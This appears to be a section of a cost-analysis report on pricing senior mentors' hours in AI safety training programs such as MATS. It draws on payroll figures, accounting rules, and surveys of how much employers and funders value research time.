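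The evidence has serious weaknesses. None of the studies randomly assigned trainees, 11 of the 13 took place at a single hospital, and only two had a low risk of bias. Residents may also choose complicated cases because they learn more from them, which would make residents look slower than they are. The question still matters because Medicare, the American public insurer, paid teaching hospitals more than $10 billion in 2019, about $110,000 per resident, on the premise that trainees make care more expensive.

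The difference between students and residents is probably the most useful finding for AI safety programs. Someone who can already do much of the job returns more than someone still learning the basics, so a program for experienced engineers or PhD students may displace less research than one for undergraduates. The size of the gain doesn't carry over to AI safety, because a resident treats patients the physician would have had to treat anyway, while an AI safety trainee may work on a question the mentor would never have taken up.

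Software engineering is closer to research, because engineers also need long stretches of concentration. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied engineers at a large online retailer between 2019 and 2024. Some teams sat together, while others had members in different buildings or cities. When the offices closed in 2020, the teams that had sat together were separated, and much less changed for the others. The researchers compared the teams before and after the closure to measure the effect of sitting together.

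Sitting near teammates increased the comments engineers received on their code by 18.3 percent, and new and young engineers benefited most. Experienced engineers, who gave the most feedback, wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. The gap in output between them and experienced engineers on more spread-out teams disappeared when the offices closed and grew again when they reopened. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reported an estimate from an earlier version of the study that sitting together reduced the number of programs engineers wrote each month by 23 percent. The drop was larger for senior engineers than for junior ones.

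The 23 percent is too broad to measure the research a mentor loses. It includes every effect of sitting together, such as conversation and interruptions unrelated to teaching, and some of it comes from juniors who spent time learning. It also leaves out improvements in quality. After the firm required three days a week in the office, engineers on teams that sat together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than those on scattered teams, and younger and newer engineers gained about twice as much as the average engineer. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together also continued to write better code after everyone went remote.

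The study tentatively suggests that experts can lose output while they help others, even when nobody sets aside hours for teaching. It also suggests that a mentor who shares an office with her trainees may give more help, and lose more of her own work, than one on a weekly call, even if both spend the same time in meetings. In-person programs should therefore take particular care to log informal questions and recovery time.

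Emanuel and colleagues also found that, while the offices were closed, engineers who had trained on teams that sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs. Their employer had paid for the training, but another firm received some of the benefit. A laboratory that lends its researchers to MATS runs the same risk. If a trainee joins a different laboratory, the one that lent the mentor gets nothing from the trainee's later work, though the field still benefits.

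### AI agents as another use of the hour

A senior researcher can now give an AI agent (a system that writes and runs code with little supervision) a task she might once have given a junior. This affects the estimate mainly by changing the value of the research help the junior gives her in return for mentoring. That help is worth the time she would have needed to do the work herself, which may be much less with an agent.

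In the example with a net loss, the trainees returned 72 hours of work. If agents would let the mentor do that work in 24 hours, the trainees have saved her only 24, and the displaced research rises from 120 hours to 168, or 42 per trainee. If the trainees also use agents to work three times as fast, and spend the extra time on things the mentor needs, they return three times as much work and the displaced research goes back to 120 hours. The estimate therefore depends on whether agents speed up the mentor more than her trainees.

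Nanda's advice gives some reason to think that language models speed up mentors more than trainees. In September 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the models were quite bad at expert work but "pretty good at junior-level performance", and suggested treating them like a group of not very competent interns. He encouraged people to hand coding to an agent when they only need the result, but said that people who are learning to code should write it themselves and use the model as a tutor. A trainee who follows this advice will gain less speed than her mentor, at least at first. His assessment is now a year old and models have improved, so it may understate how much junior work a mentor can delegate to them.

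Agents may also reduce the mentor hours a trainee needs. Nanda recommended them for finding relevant papers, criticising drafts and testing whether a reader has understood a paper, all of which a mentor might otherwise do. The log will already reflect any such reduction, so the formula should not subtract it again.

Neel Nanda has kept mentoring rather than switching to agents. In the same interview, given after he had set out to become a "power user" of language models, he named MATS as his main way of mentoring. According to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's profile of his stream, he is keen to take on more trainees. His choice shows that one researcher still finds trainees worthwhile, though not necessarily because they save him time. He also values making other researchers better, and directing an agent doesn't add a researcher to the field.

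These remarks are not a measurement. A program could get closer to one by asking mentors at the end of each cohort how long the work their trainees returned would have taken them with the tools they had at the time. It could also have mentors give some tasks to trainees and comparable ones to AI agents, and log the hours they spend explaining the tasks and checking and correcting the results. An estimate from 2023, when a mentor might have had to write all that code by hand, would probably overstate the time today's trainees save her.

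## Pricing the hour at salary

The $150 an hour in the earlier examples was invented. A real salary price comes from an employer's payroll. The mentor's pay is only part of it, and the result depends on what else goes in and how many hours make up a working year:

**salary price = (pay + benefits and employer taxes + overhead) ÷ hours worked in a year**

### From annual pay to an hourly price

Education researchers face the same calculation when they cost a teacher's time. *Empirical Support for Establishing Common Assumptions in Cost Research in Education* (2021) reviewed 81 papers in that field and recommended standard values. In private education, benefits make up 28.2 percent of what an employer spends on a worker and wages make up the other 71.8 percent, so the amount to add to a salary for benefits is 28.2 ÷ 71.8, or 39.2 percent. In public education, the amount to add is 53.8 percent.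 Adding only 28.2 percent in the private case is an easy mistake, and it would understate the cost of someone who earns $170,000 by nearly $19,000.

These rates already include the employer's payroll taxes. They may be slightly too high, because the government statistics behind them count paid leave as a benefit, and an annual salary includes it too. They are also too high for very large salaries, because health insurance costs about the same for someone on $400,000 as for someone on $170,000, and the largest American payroll tax applies only up to an earnings ceiling. The examples below therefore assume 20 percent for the best-paid mentors.

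Overhead covers offices, administration and maintenance. The 2021 paper suggests adding 19.2 percent for a program that adds to a school's work, such as an after-school club, and possibly nothing for one that replaces one math curriculum with another, since the school would run the same offices. By that reasoning, a laboratory pays no additional rent when its researcher mentors for an hour, but it would need more office space if it hired someone to cover for her. The examples add overhead at 20 percent of pay and benefits. An estimate of the immediate expense alone should leave overhead out.

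The American government officially uses 2,087 working hours a year, or 40 hours every week. The American Time Use Survey gives 1,894 and the OECD 1,790, because both allow for holidays and paid leave. The examples use 1,894.

Unpaid overtime should usually be left out when dividing salary by hours worked. American schoolteachers have contracts for about 1,200 hours a year but report working almost 2,000, and dividing their salary by the larger number undervalues their time because some of those hours are unpaid. In one evaluation of a teaching method, switching from contract hours to reported hours cut the cost per student from $2,160 to $1,650. Research jobs are less clear-cut, because if a laboratory hires people on the understanding that they will work 50 hours a week, their salary covers all 50.

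### What mentors cost in 2025 and 2026

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, offers $120,000 to $190,000 a year for a 40-hour week in its advertisement *Research Scientist*. A senior researcher would probably earn more than the midpoint, so suppose she earns $170,000. Benefits add $66,640 and overhead adds $47,328, bringing the total to $283,968. Dividing by 1,894 hours gives $150 an hour, so the invented figure was about right for this kind of employer. The price would be $136 with 2,087 hours and $159 with 1,790.

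Some nonprofits pay more. METR advertises $286,000 to $503,000 in its combined posting for researchers, *Member of Technical Staff*. According to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, the range covers only base salary, and METR may pay "much higher" for exceptional people. The midpoint works out to $300 an hour, twice the FAR.AI figure.

Professors often have nine-month contracts. Suppose a private university pays a professor $150,000 for nine months, an assumed figure. Nine-twelfths of 1,894 hours is about 1,420, and the price comes to $176 an hour. Dividing by all 1,894 hours would give $132, as if the university had also paid for her summer. If she mentors in July and no grant covers her summer salary, her employer loses nothing.

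Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, pay more than FAR.AI but not always more than METR. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted on June 30, offers $350,000 to $500,000. The midpoint of that range gives $323 an hour before equity. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), posted in April, offers $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity, and bonuses for eligible employees.

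| Mentor | Annual pay | Benefits and taxes | Overhead | Hours | Salary price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit researcher, FAR.AI range | $170,000 | $66,640 | $47,328 | 1,894 | $150 |
| Nonprofit researcher, METR range | $394,500 | $78,900 | $94,680 | 1,894 | $300 |
| Professor, assumed salary | $150,000 | $58,800 | $41,760 | 1,420 | $176 |
| Laboratory researcher, Anthropic range | $425,000 | $85,000 | $102,000 | 1,894 | $323 |
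| The same, with $400,000 of equity a year (assumed) | $825,000 | $85,000 | $102,000 | 1,894 | $534 |

Posted ranges are only a rough guide to what any one mentor earns, and they change. Another copy of the Anthropic advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, lists $315,000 to $340,000, which would lower the price from $323 to $249. An estimate should therefore include the date of its pay data. For American nonprofits, a program could also check the public annual tax filings, which list the pay of officers and the best-paid employees but come out months after the year they cover.

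Equity belongs in the salary price because the employer gives it in return for work. The simplest method is to take its value on the day of the grant and spread it over the years in which the researcher earns the shares. If the shares later triple in price, the increase is an investment gain rather than pay for her work. The advertisements don't state the equity's value, and shares in a private company are hard to value from outside. The last row of the table uses an assumed value of $400,000 a year, which adds $211 to every hour. An estimate that includes laboratory mentors should show the price with and without equity, because a guess about share values could otherwise affect the result more than all the known pay figures.

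### How economists and accountants price donated work

Education economists price donated labour with the *ingredients method*. They list every resource a program uses, no matter who paid for it, then price each one and add up the prices. In a discussion summarised by the National Academies, Levin, who developed the method, stressed that a volunteer's work is not simply free, because a program elsewhere may have to pay for the same work.

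Under the American Institutes for Research's *Standards for the Economic Evaluation of Educational and Social Programs* (2021), analysts using this method should price people's time at total compensation, including benefits and bonuses. They should price volunteers at the market rate for the role they fill and the qualifications it requires. If there is no market for that work, they can use average pay in occupations with similar skills. By these standards, an unpaid SPAR mentor costs as much as a paid one with the same duties and experience.

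US federal grant rules distinguish two cases that are both common among AI safety mentors. The eCFR's *Cost sharing*, which covers contributions that count toward a grant recipient's share of the costs, values a volunteer's hour at the rate for similar paid work in the recipient organisation or its labour market. When another organisation lends an employee, her hour is valued at her regular pay plus benefits and overhead, provided she uses the skills she is normally paid for. An Anthropic researcher who mentors during working hours with her employer's approval would fall under the second rule. If she mentors in her own time at the weekend, the first rule would apply and the price could be much lower.

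Both rules price the work the mentor does for the program. *Can I use donated goods or services*, guidance from an American government health website, gives the example of a doctor who volunteers as an intake coordinator. The clinic can't claim a doctor's hourly rate for that work. The opportunity cost of the hour can be higher than the value of the work. The mentor in the earlier tally spent 28 hours on selection, which cost her employer $4,200. If program staff could have done it equally well at $60 an hour, the service was worth $1,680. A cost estimate should still use the $4,200. The program could save others the $2,520 difference by giving the work to its own staff.

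Accounting rules for American nonprofits are narrower. According to the accounting firm PwC, a nonprofit must record a donated service as income and as an equal expense if the work requires specialised skills that the donor has, and the nonprofit would typically have had to buy the service otherwise. (A separate test covers work that creates or improves an asset, such as a building.) The nonprofit records what it would have been charged, even if it could never have afforded it. In one of PwC's examples, members of religious orders teach unpaid at a university, which would have had to pay staff $2.5 million for the same work. The university records $2.5 million of donations and $2.5 million of pay.

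AI safety mentors clearly have specialised skills, but it is less clear whether a program would have to buy their time if they didn't donate it. BlueDot pays its mentors, which suggests that some programs would. SPAR might run fewer projects instead. PwC describes a college that usually runs its telephone fundraising with unpaid students. When a telemarketing company lends its staff for free, the college records nothing, because it wouldn't have paid for the calls. An accountant could reasonably take the same view of SPAR.

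Organisations that receive donated services must describe them in the notes to their accounts, even if they don't record a value, and may do so by giving the number of hours. *Not-for-Profit Entities*, an update from FASB, the board that sets American accounting standards, requires nonprofits to disclose more about the services they do record, for financial years that began after June 15, 2021. Hours are more useful for a cost estimate than a dollar figure, because a reader can apply any hourly price to them.

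### The case for the salary price and three objections

The main advantage of the salary price is that other people can check it. An auditor can compare the rate with payroll and the hours with the mentor's log, and two analysts who use the same rules should get nearly the same answer. Nobody has to judge the mentor's research, which would be awkward for a program that depends on her goodwill. Programs can also compare their results with one another and with decades of cost studies in education. The research-value price has none of these advantages, because someone has to estimate what an hour of research was worth.

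Pricing the hour at salary may greatly undervalue work at nonprofits. The FAR.AI researcher in the table earns $255,000 a year less than the Anthropic one. If she could have had the Anthropic job, she is giving up about $135 an hour, before benefits and equity. That forgone pay should not be added to the cost of mentoring, because she would have given it up even if she had spent the hour on research. But her willingness to work for less does show that her pay is a poor guide to what the research is worth, and the salary price does not correct for this.

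Pay at frontier laboratories has a different problem because it reflects what the company expects to gain, which may be more or less than the benefit to safety. Work that makes a model more reliable may earn the company a great deal while doing little to prevent serious harm. A method that every laboratory can copy may prevent a lot of harm, but the company that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. The $323 is still correct for the company, but for the whole field it makes more sense to ask what a safety organisation would have to pay someone to do the same research. Much of a laboratory's payroll is also money that would never have gone to AI safety.

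The third objection is that pricing by salary is unfair between mentors, since two people who do equally good research could cost $150 and $534 an hour. At 72 hours per trainee, as in the earlier tally, the first mentor adds $10,800 to the cost of each trainee and the second adds $38,448, although the field loses the same amount of research either way.

Education researchers deal with a milder version of this problem by using national average prices. One student support program cost $1,540 per student at Boston prices and $1,370 at national ones, and *Empirical Support for Establishing Common Assumptions in Cost Research in Education* generally recommends the national figure for comparisons. AI safety programs could similarly agree on a standard price. At $200 an hour for every senior mentor, each trainee in the example would cost $14,400 in mentor time. The $200 could not be checked against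 any payroll, so a program should also publish its hours and let readers substitute their own price. An employer that wants to know its own costs should still use its own pay rates.

### When money can replace the hour

Pricing a mentor's hour at her salary is right for the field if the field can hire someone else, at the going wage, to do an equal hour of the research she gave up. Otherwise that research is lost, and her salary is a poor measure of the loss.

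An equal hour is hard to buy. The mentor in the earlier example spent 288 hours on her trainees, about 15 percent of a working year. Few employers can hire a senior researcher for only those hours over one winter, although an employer that lends out seven such mentors loses about one full-time position and could try to fill it. The replacement also has to be someone who would not otherwise have done equally useful safety research. If a laboratory hires the replacement from METR, it recovers its mentor's hours, but the field has the same number of researchers as before.

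Replacing mentors' time is even harder at scale. The National Academies warn that current market prices may understate a resource's long-term cost if demand for it is likely to grow a lot. At 35 to 72 hours per fellow, the totals from the two earlier tallies, the estimated 2,000 fellows in 2026 would need 70,000 to 144,000 mentor hours, or roughly 37 to 76 full-time years. One organisation might find one more senior researcher at the posted salary, but if every organisation tried to replace its mentors' hours at once, salaries would probably rise well before they had all succeeded.

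In practice, money can probably replace some of the lost hours but not all of them. A blended price allows for this:

**blended price = k × salary price + (1 − k) × research-value price**

Here *k* is the share of lost hours that money can replace, so the blend goes from the research-value price alone when *k* is 0 to the salary price alone when *k* is 1. The blend applies to hours of displaced research, which are already net of the trainees' help. Its research-value price should therefore be the full value of an hour of the mentor's research ($400 in the first section's example), not the $300 that remained after the trainee's help.

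### A worked example, and what would settle k

Suppose AI safety organisations ran 12 searches for senior researchers over two years. Five ended with a hire as good as they needed, but one came from another safety organisation, which could not replace that person. That leaves four successes in 12, or one-third. The posts stayed open for six months on average, so the new hires covered three-quarters of the two years. Multiplying one-third by three-quarters gives a *k* of 0.25.

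The mentor who spent 288 hours on four trainees displaced 120 hours of research, net of their help. Her salary price is $150, and an hour of her research is worth $400 to the field:

**0.25 × $150 + 0.75 × $400 = $337.50 for each lost hour**

For 120 hours, that comes to $40,500, or $10,125 per trainee. The formula for full cost includes every mentor hour, so the $40,500 has to be spread over all 288, which gives about $141 an hour. This is slightly less than the salary price of $150 an hour because fewer than half of her hours became a net loss of research, even though the blend values most of that loss at $400 an hour. Charging every mentor hour at salary would have given $43,200.

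| Share money can replace (k) | Price of a lost hour | Total for 120 lost hours | Price per mentor hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | $48,000 | $167 |
| 0.25 | $337.50 | $40,500 | $141 |
| 0.5 | $275 | $33,000 | $115 |
| 1 | $150 | $18,000 | $63 |

The example leaves out the cost of the search. Reading applications and interviewing candidates also takes senior researchers' time, and an employer may have to raise its offer to attract someone. The salary price of the hours that money replaces should include both costs.

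The limited evidence suggests that *k* is low for senior people. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. It adds that the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often large, and that organisations may fail to hire anyone, especially for relatively senior posts. These are general impressions from a careers guide that encourages people to enter the field, and it includes no count of failed searches. METR's readiness to pay above its posted salary range is also consistent with a low *k*, but it implies that offering more money sometimes helps fill a post.

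A better estimate of *k* would start with employers' records of how long each senior search took, whether it ended in a hire, where the hire came from, and how she compared with the researcher she was meant to match. Counting open advertisements would not be enough. METR has merged all its researcher applications into one posting, which could stay online for years while the organisation hires steadily. Employers can also take down advertisements because they have given up.

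Employers could also look at what happened when a senior researcher was away. METR gives new parents 21 weeks of leave, considerably more time than the 288 hours in the example. If colleagues or temporary hires kept the researcher's projects going without dropping equally useful work of their own, the employer could probably use money or slack to replace many mentor hours too. If the projects stopped until she came back, *k* is probably close to zero for hours like hers, whatever her salary.

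## Pricing the hour at the value of the lost research

When money can't buy a replacement for the research a mentor gives up, the field loses that research. The research-value price is the dollar value of that loss. Nobody sells research hours to the field as a whole, so the value has to come from somebody's judgment. Judgments from mentors, employers and funders, converted to hourly prices, range from under $100 to more than $3,000.

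### What it means for an hour to be worth $400

An hour of research is worth $400 to the field if someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI would be equally happy with the research or with another $400 for the best project still short of money. The price is an exchange rate between research and money, so it rises when research becomes more useful or money becomes less useful. If donors had already paid for every promising project, an extra dollar might do half as much good, and the same hour of research would then be worth $800.

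The argument for this price is that a researcher's salary understates what the field loses when she mentors. A nonprofit that pays $150 for an hour of her work expects the research to be worth more than that, or it would spend the money on something else. If the research is worth $400, the field gains $250 from employing her for that hour. When she spends the hour mentoring instead, the field loses the full $400, and a price based on her salary leaves out the $250 gain that justified hiring her.

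The research-value price can also be lower than the salary price. A researcher who spends a year on a mistaken idea costs her employer as much as one who spends it on a good idea, but the field loses almost nothing when mentoring takes an hour away from the mistaken one. Few mentors or employers would admit that their own work or a recent hire's has so little value.

The prices in this section are for an hour of the mentor's own research, so they apply only to the research hours that mentoring displaces. In the earlier example with a net loss, 288 mentor hours displaced 120 hours of research.

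### What MATS mentors said an hour was worth

After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS asked mentors how large a grant would be worth as much to them as their research manager's help. It also asked how many extra productive hours the research manager had given them over the ten weeks. MATS put the same questions to trainees. Using the answers from people who reported extra hours, it calculated that the average mentor valued an hour at $690 and the average trainee at $160.

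| | Mentors | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Grant equal to research management, mean | $5,900 | $1,711 |
| Grant equal to research management, median | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Extra productive hours, mean | 8.9 | 21 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 4.0 | 10 |
| All grants ÷ all hours | $677 | $80 |
| Hourly value that MATS reported | $690 | $160 |

The mentors' grants totaled $88,000 and their hours about 130, or $677 an hour. Dividing the median grant by the median hours gives $750, so the $690 for mentors doesn't depend much on the method. The $160 for trainees does. Their grants totaled $95,810 and their hours 1,200, or only $80 an hour. Leaving out the people who gained no hours can't raise that figure, because it removes grants but no hours.

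MATS probably calculated an hourly value for each person and then averaged those values, which gives a lot of weight to people who gained very little time. Suppose one mentor gains one hour, another gains ten, and each names a grant of $3,000. Their hourly values are $3,000 and $300, which average $1,650. Together they would give up $6,000 for 11 hours, or about $545 an hour. An estimate of what many lost hours cost should divide total dollars by total hours in this way.

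The $690 is based on few mentors' answers. Dividing the totals by the means shows that about 15 answered, and MATS used only those who had gained time. The mean grant is almost twice the median, so a few large answers probably account for much of the total. If one mentor had named $30,000, that answer alone would be about a third of the $88,000.

The grants people named also covered benefits other than time. One mentor said the research manager's meetings had brought up small problems that he would otherwise have caught much later, if at all. Another said the research manager had given the trainees' projects a structure that he had neither the time nor quite the ability to provide. Some people reported no extra hours and still named a grant above zero, so they were clearly valuing something else. Leaving them out doesn't remove these other benefits from the estimate, because mentors who did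 gain hours presumably got them too. If time accounted for half of what those mentors valued, an hour would be worth about $345.

It is also unclear which hours the mentors had in mind. They estimated that research management helped them accomplish 12 percent more during the program. Mentors spent roughly eight hours a week on trainees that winter, and 12 percent of that over ten weeks is close to ten hours, which fits the 8.9 hours they reported. Twelve percent of a full-time job would be 48 hours, which would put the mean grant at only about $120 an hour. Mentors were probably thinking about their work for MATS, so the $690 may be closer to the value of an hour of mentoring than of an hour of research.

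Finally, the grant would have gone to the mentor, who would have named a sum close to a research value if she imagined spending it on research, or closer to her wage if she imagined it as income. MATS suggested that mentors named larger sums than trainees partly because mentors had better-paid jobs. $690 isn't far above the salary price for a laboratory researcher whose pay and equity already cost $534 an hour.

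### What employers said about losing a senior hire

Employers have named much larger sums. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (80,000 Hours, 2018) reports a survey of 37 leaders about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported AI safety work. One question asked how much money the organisation would need today to make up for the loss if a typical recent hire had to stop all work for three years. Twenty-seven leaders answered for a senior hire.

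Three years at 2,000 hours a year is 6,000 hours. The table shows the 2017 and 2018 answers divided by 6,000.

| Senior hire | 2017 | Per hour | 2018 | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $83 | $380,000 | $63 |
| Median | $1,000,000 | $167 | $3,000,000 | $500 |
| Mean | $8,200,000 | $1,367 | $7,400,000 | $1,233 |
| 90th percentile | $19,000,000 | $3,167 | $20,000,000 | $3,333 |

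Later accounts usually give the mean as "over $7 million", which comes to about $1,170 an hour. That figure depends heavily on the largest answers. Nine of the 27 respondents named $10 million or more, accounting for at least $90 million of the roughly $200 million total. The median is less sensitive to such answers, but it tripled in a year, from $167 to $500 an hour, while the mean fell. 80,000 Hours thought the two years' results were very similar, which is fair for a survey meant to show that leaders valued their staff highly, but a threefold difference matters a great deal when setting an hourly price.

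Most respondents did not run AI safety laboratories. DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had one respondent each. Others came from charity evaluators, animal welfare groups and organisations that support the movement. The senior roles they typically had in mind were director of operations, director of research, and chief executive or founder. Losing a founder for three years could close a small organisation, which is a different kind of loss from a researcher giving up a few weeks of her own work.

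The question does suit mentors in one respect, though, because it asked about someone the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust, and most mentors fit that description. A new hire would be worth less because the organisation would first have to search for and train her. The 2018 figures do include the saving from not having to run another search, which should be subtracted from the price because a mentor hasn't left her job. This adjustment is probably small. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* gives an illustration that values a month of senior staff time spent on hiring at $100,000, which is about $17 an hour when spread over 6,000 hours.

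Salary requires a larger adjustment in the other direction. 80,000 Hours defines the value a hire adds as her impact minus her salary, her managers' time and other costs. A respondent who reasoned this way would have subtracted the salary, because the organisation stops paying someone who leaves. But it keeps paying someone who mentors, so the salary has to be added back to get the full value of the lost research. Adding the earlier salary price of $150 to the 2018 median of $500 gives $650. This does not count the hour twice, because the respondent had already subtracted the salary.

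Managers' time works the same way. In another 80,000 Hours example, a hire produces $150,000 of value a year and takes up $100,000 of a manager's time, so she adds $50,000. If she spent the year mentoring for an outside program and her manager still spent as much time on her, the loss would be the full $150,000. It isn't clear how many respondents made either subtraction. Most seem to have answered within a couple of minutes, and 80,000 Hours thought they could easily have forgotten the manager's time.

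### Why the 2024 answers have no hourly equivalent

A more recent survey divided the question into parts. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism to survey 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who lead organisations and projects that support the effective altruism movement. The mean answers were:

| What the money would make up for | Junior | Senior |
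|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second-choice applicant | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the role unfilled | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The movement not gaining a person with the same lifetime potential | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The middle row is closest to a lost mentor hour, because nobody does the work. The top row assumes that someone else does most of the work, so using that row in the previous section's blended price would adjust for replacement twice.

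But respondents who were asked about an unfilled role weren't told how long it would stay unfilled, and the hourly price depends on the period assumed. If they imagined one year, $1.45 million comes to $725 an hour. Three years gives $242, and five gives $145, slightly less than the $150 salary price. The lifetime figure has the same problem, since $7.3 million is $365 an hour over ten years of work and $183 over twenty.

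The 2024 figure for an unfilled senior role is about a fifth of the 2018 mean, but this doesn't show that senior people became less valuable, because the two surveys asked different questions. The 2018 question specified a three-year period and assumed the person couldn't work anywhere else. Rethink Priorities cites both differences as reasons the 2024 figures are lower. The two surveys would give the same hourly price if the 2024 respondents had pictured a role that stayed empty for about seven months.

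Rethink Priorities also warned readers not to put too much weight on the results. Participants had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some said they might have answered differently with more time. Some found the questions about hires especially hard to understand. The highest answer to each of these questions was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Some of that spread may be real, because organisations differ in how much they need a given hire. The organisers had also chosen attendees with a particular focus on the movement's branding and its funding decisions, and these people don't necessarily know what an hour of AI safety research is worth.

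Newer sources do little to settle the matter. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 people who ran organisations working on advanced AI said about hiring, but it gives no dollar values for hires. Respondents found it hardest to recruit chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Senior researchers weren't on the list, although the survey covered many kinds of work besides research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of literature on hiring in the field published by late April 2026, describes senior talent as scarce, but warns that in many cases the only available sources are outdated or unreliable.

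### What funders pay and what they might pay

A funder's choices should be better evidence, because a funder can compare research with everything else it could buy. The 2018 survey asked how much the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should be willing to pay to add one person who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million and the mean was $3.29 million. The answers varied less than those about senior hires, with the 90th percentile 23 times the 10th rather than 53 times.

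This is the only one of these questions that names AI safety researchers, but it covers a whole career. At 2,000 hours a year, $2.5 million comes to $417 an hour if the first three years provide all the value, and $125 if the value is spread over ten. The person only had to be employable at one of these organisations, so she might be more junior than most mentors. The respondents were mostly guessing on behalf of a funder they didn't work for. Some may have assumed the money would come out of that year's grants for similar work, and others that it would come out of the last dollars Open Philanthropy would ever spend, perhaps on global health decades later.

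*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a later survey that reached more people with experience of AI grantmaking. A blogger asked readers to compare various goods with one additional technical researcher from a program like MATS. He kept 50 of 61 responses, dropping the others mostly because they failed a comprehension check. The median respondent thought that $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker was worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 each. The answers varied widely, and the blogger recommended treating them only as a very rough starting point.

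The $125,000 can be used to check whether a funder's views are consistent, but not directly as the price of a mentor's hour, because it is the value of a trainee who becomes a researcher. A commenter on the survey estimated that $100,000 was four to five times what it cost MATS to add one more place, which puts the cost of a place at $20,000 to $25,000. If half of the trainees would have become researchers anyway, an additional place is worth $62,500 to the funder, or $37,500 after subtracting the higher cost estimate. In the earlier example, each trainee displaced 30 hours of research. A funder who accepts all these figures should want MATS to add the place only if a lost research hour is worth less than $1,250.

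That limit is well above the 2018 median and about the same as the mean, but it would rule out the $3,333 at the 90th percentile. It may be too high, because survey respondents valued a typical graduate and the last person admitted could be weaker. One commenter argued that the marginal graduate must be worse than the median one. Another replied that MATS mentors choose trainees by such different criteria that the gap in quality would be small, and that one more place sometimes lets MATS support another mentor. Places may also cost more now, since the current stipend and advertised compute alone come to $43,200.

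Actual pay gives a lower figure. Donors to nonprofits pay for senior safety research at roughly the $150 to $300 an hour calculated from the FAR.AI and METR advertisements. Donors who do so willingly must think the research is worth at least that much, and they may think it is worth far more but be unable to find anyone else to hire. Pay at a frontier laboratory doesn't set even a minimum value for the field, because the company may be paying for commercial benefits.

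Another way to use real payments is to multiply a trainee's stipend by the ratio of senior to junior value. The surveys disagree widely about what staff are worth but less about this ratio. A senior hire was worth 4 times as much as a junior one at the 2017 median, 6.7 times at the 2018 median, and 5.3 times on the 2024 means for an unfilled role. MATS mentors valued an hour at 4.3 times what trainees did. The ratio is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because an organisation that places little value on extra money will overstate the dollar value of both junior and senior hires.

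MATS's extension stipend comes to about $49 an hour for a fellow who works 1,894 hours a year. If a mentor's research is worth four to seven times as much per hour, an hour of it is worth about $195 to $340. These figures leave out housing and compute, and the fellow's research could be worth more than the stipend. But the stipend pays for training as well as research, so the fellow's current work may be worth less than $49 an hour.

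The best evidence would come from funders' actual decisions on proposals at the edge of their budgets. Suppose a funder accepts a project at $250 per senior research hour and rejects an equally good one at $450 because of its price. The funder's value for an hour then lies between the two. Researchers could narrow the range with more pairs like this, but they would need rejected applications and the planned hours of senior work, and funders rarely publish either.

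### How far to discount stated values

All these prices except actual pay and stipends rely on what people said they would do, without having to do it. 80,000 Hours thought it quite likely that respondents in 2018 were mistaken. A manager can easily picture a staff member's absence, but it is harder to imagine how colleagues would adapt, or everything useful that several million dollars could buy. Leaders may also overrate the people they chose to hire. Some had probably seen the previous year's results, which could have made an answer in the millions seem normal.

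Some biases could have lowered the figures. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders might have been reluctant to name a high sum because it implies that donations to their organisation don't achieve much. They might also have overlooked how a hire would develop, such as by becoming a manager who makes later hiring easier. But 80,000 Hours concluded that mistakes were probably driving the estimates up, and advised job seekers, funders and employers not to rely on the precise numbers. The same advice applies to any hourly price derived from them.

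Another problem is that some organisations place little value on additional money. In 2018, leaders rated a shortage of talent at 2.8 out of 4 for how much it held them back, and a shortage of funding at 1.5. An organisation that can raise all the money it needs might refuse $3 million for a senior hire because it has no good use for the money. If an extra dollar is worth only 20% as much to that organisation as it would be in the best use elsewhere, the $3 million is equivalent to $600,000 in that other use, and the stated $500 an hour is equivalent to $100. Respondents could have planned to give the money to a needier organisation, but the question didn't mention this option and many probably didn't think of it.

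The 2024 survey suggests a smaller discount for its own respondents. Rethink Priorities asked them how large a one-year grant their organisations could use before additional spending became less than half as cost-effective as their spending at the time. The median answer was $5 million, more than three times the $1.45 million mean value of an unfilled senior role. For the typical organisation, an extra $1.45 million would therefore still have done at least half as much good per dollar as existing spending, which implies cutting the stated value by no more than half. The true discount might be larger, because organisations have reasons to overstate how much money they could use well.

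Dividing the value of a whole job by its hours gives an average, but the hours a mentor gives up are seldom worth the average. Suppose she does 1,000 hours of research a year. The first 700 go to her main project and are worth $600 each, and the other 300 go to side projects and are worth $200 each. Her average is $480, but if she gives up 120 hours of side projects to mentor, each lost hour is worth $200. An example from 80,000 Hours, not meant as an estimate, shows how misleading averages can be. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year to the charities it recommended. That comes to $4 million per employee, or $2,000 an hour. But charities wouldn't necessarily receive $2,000 less if one employee spent an hour helping a student.

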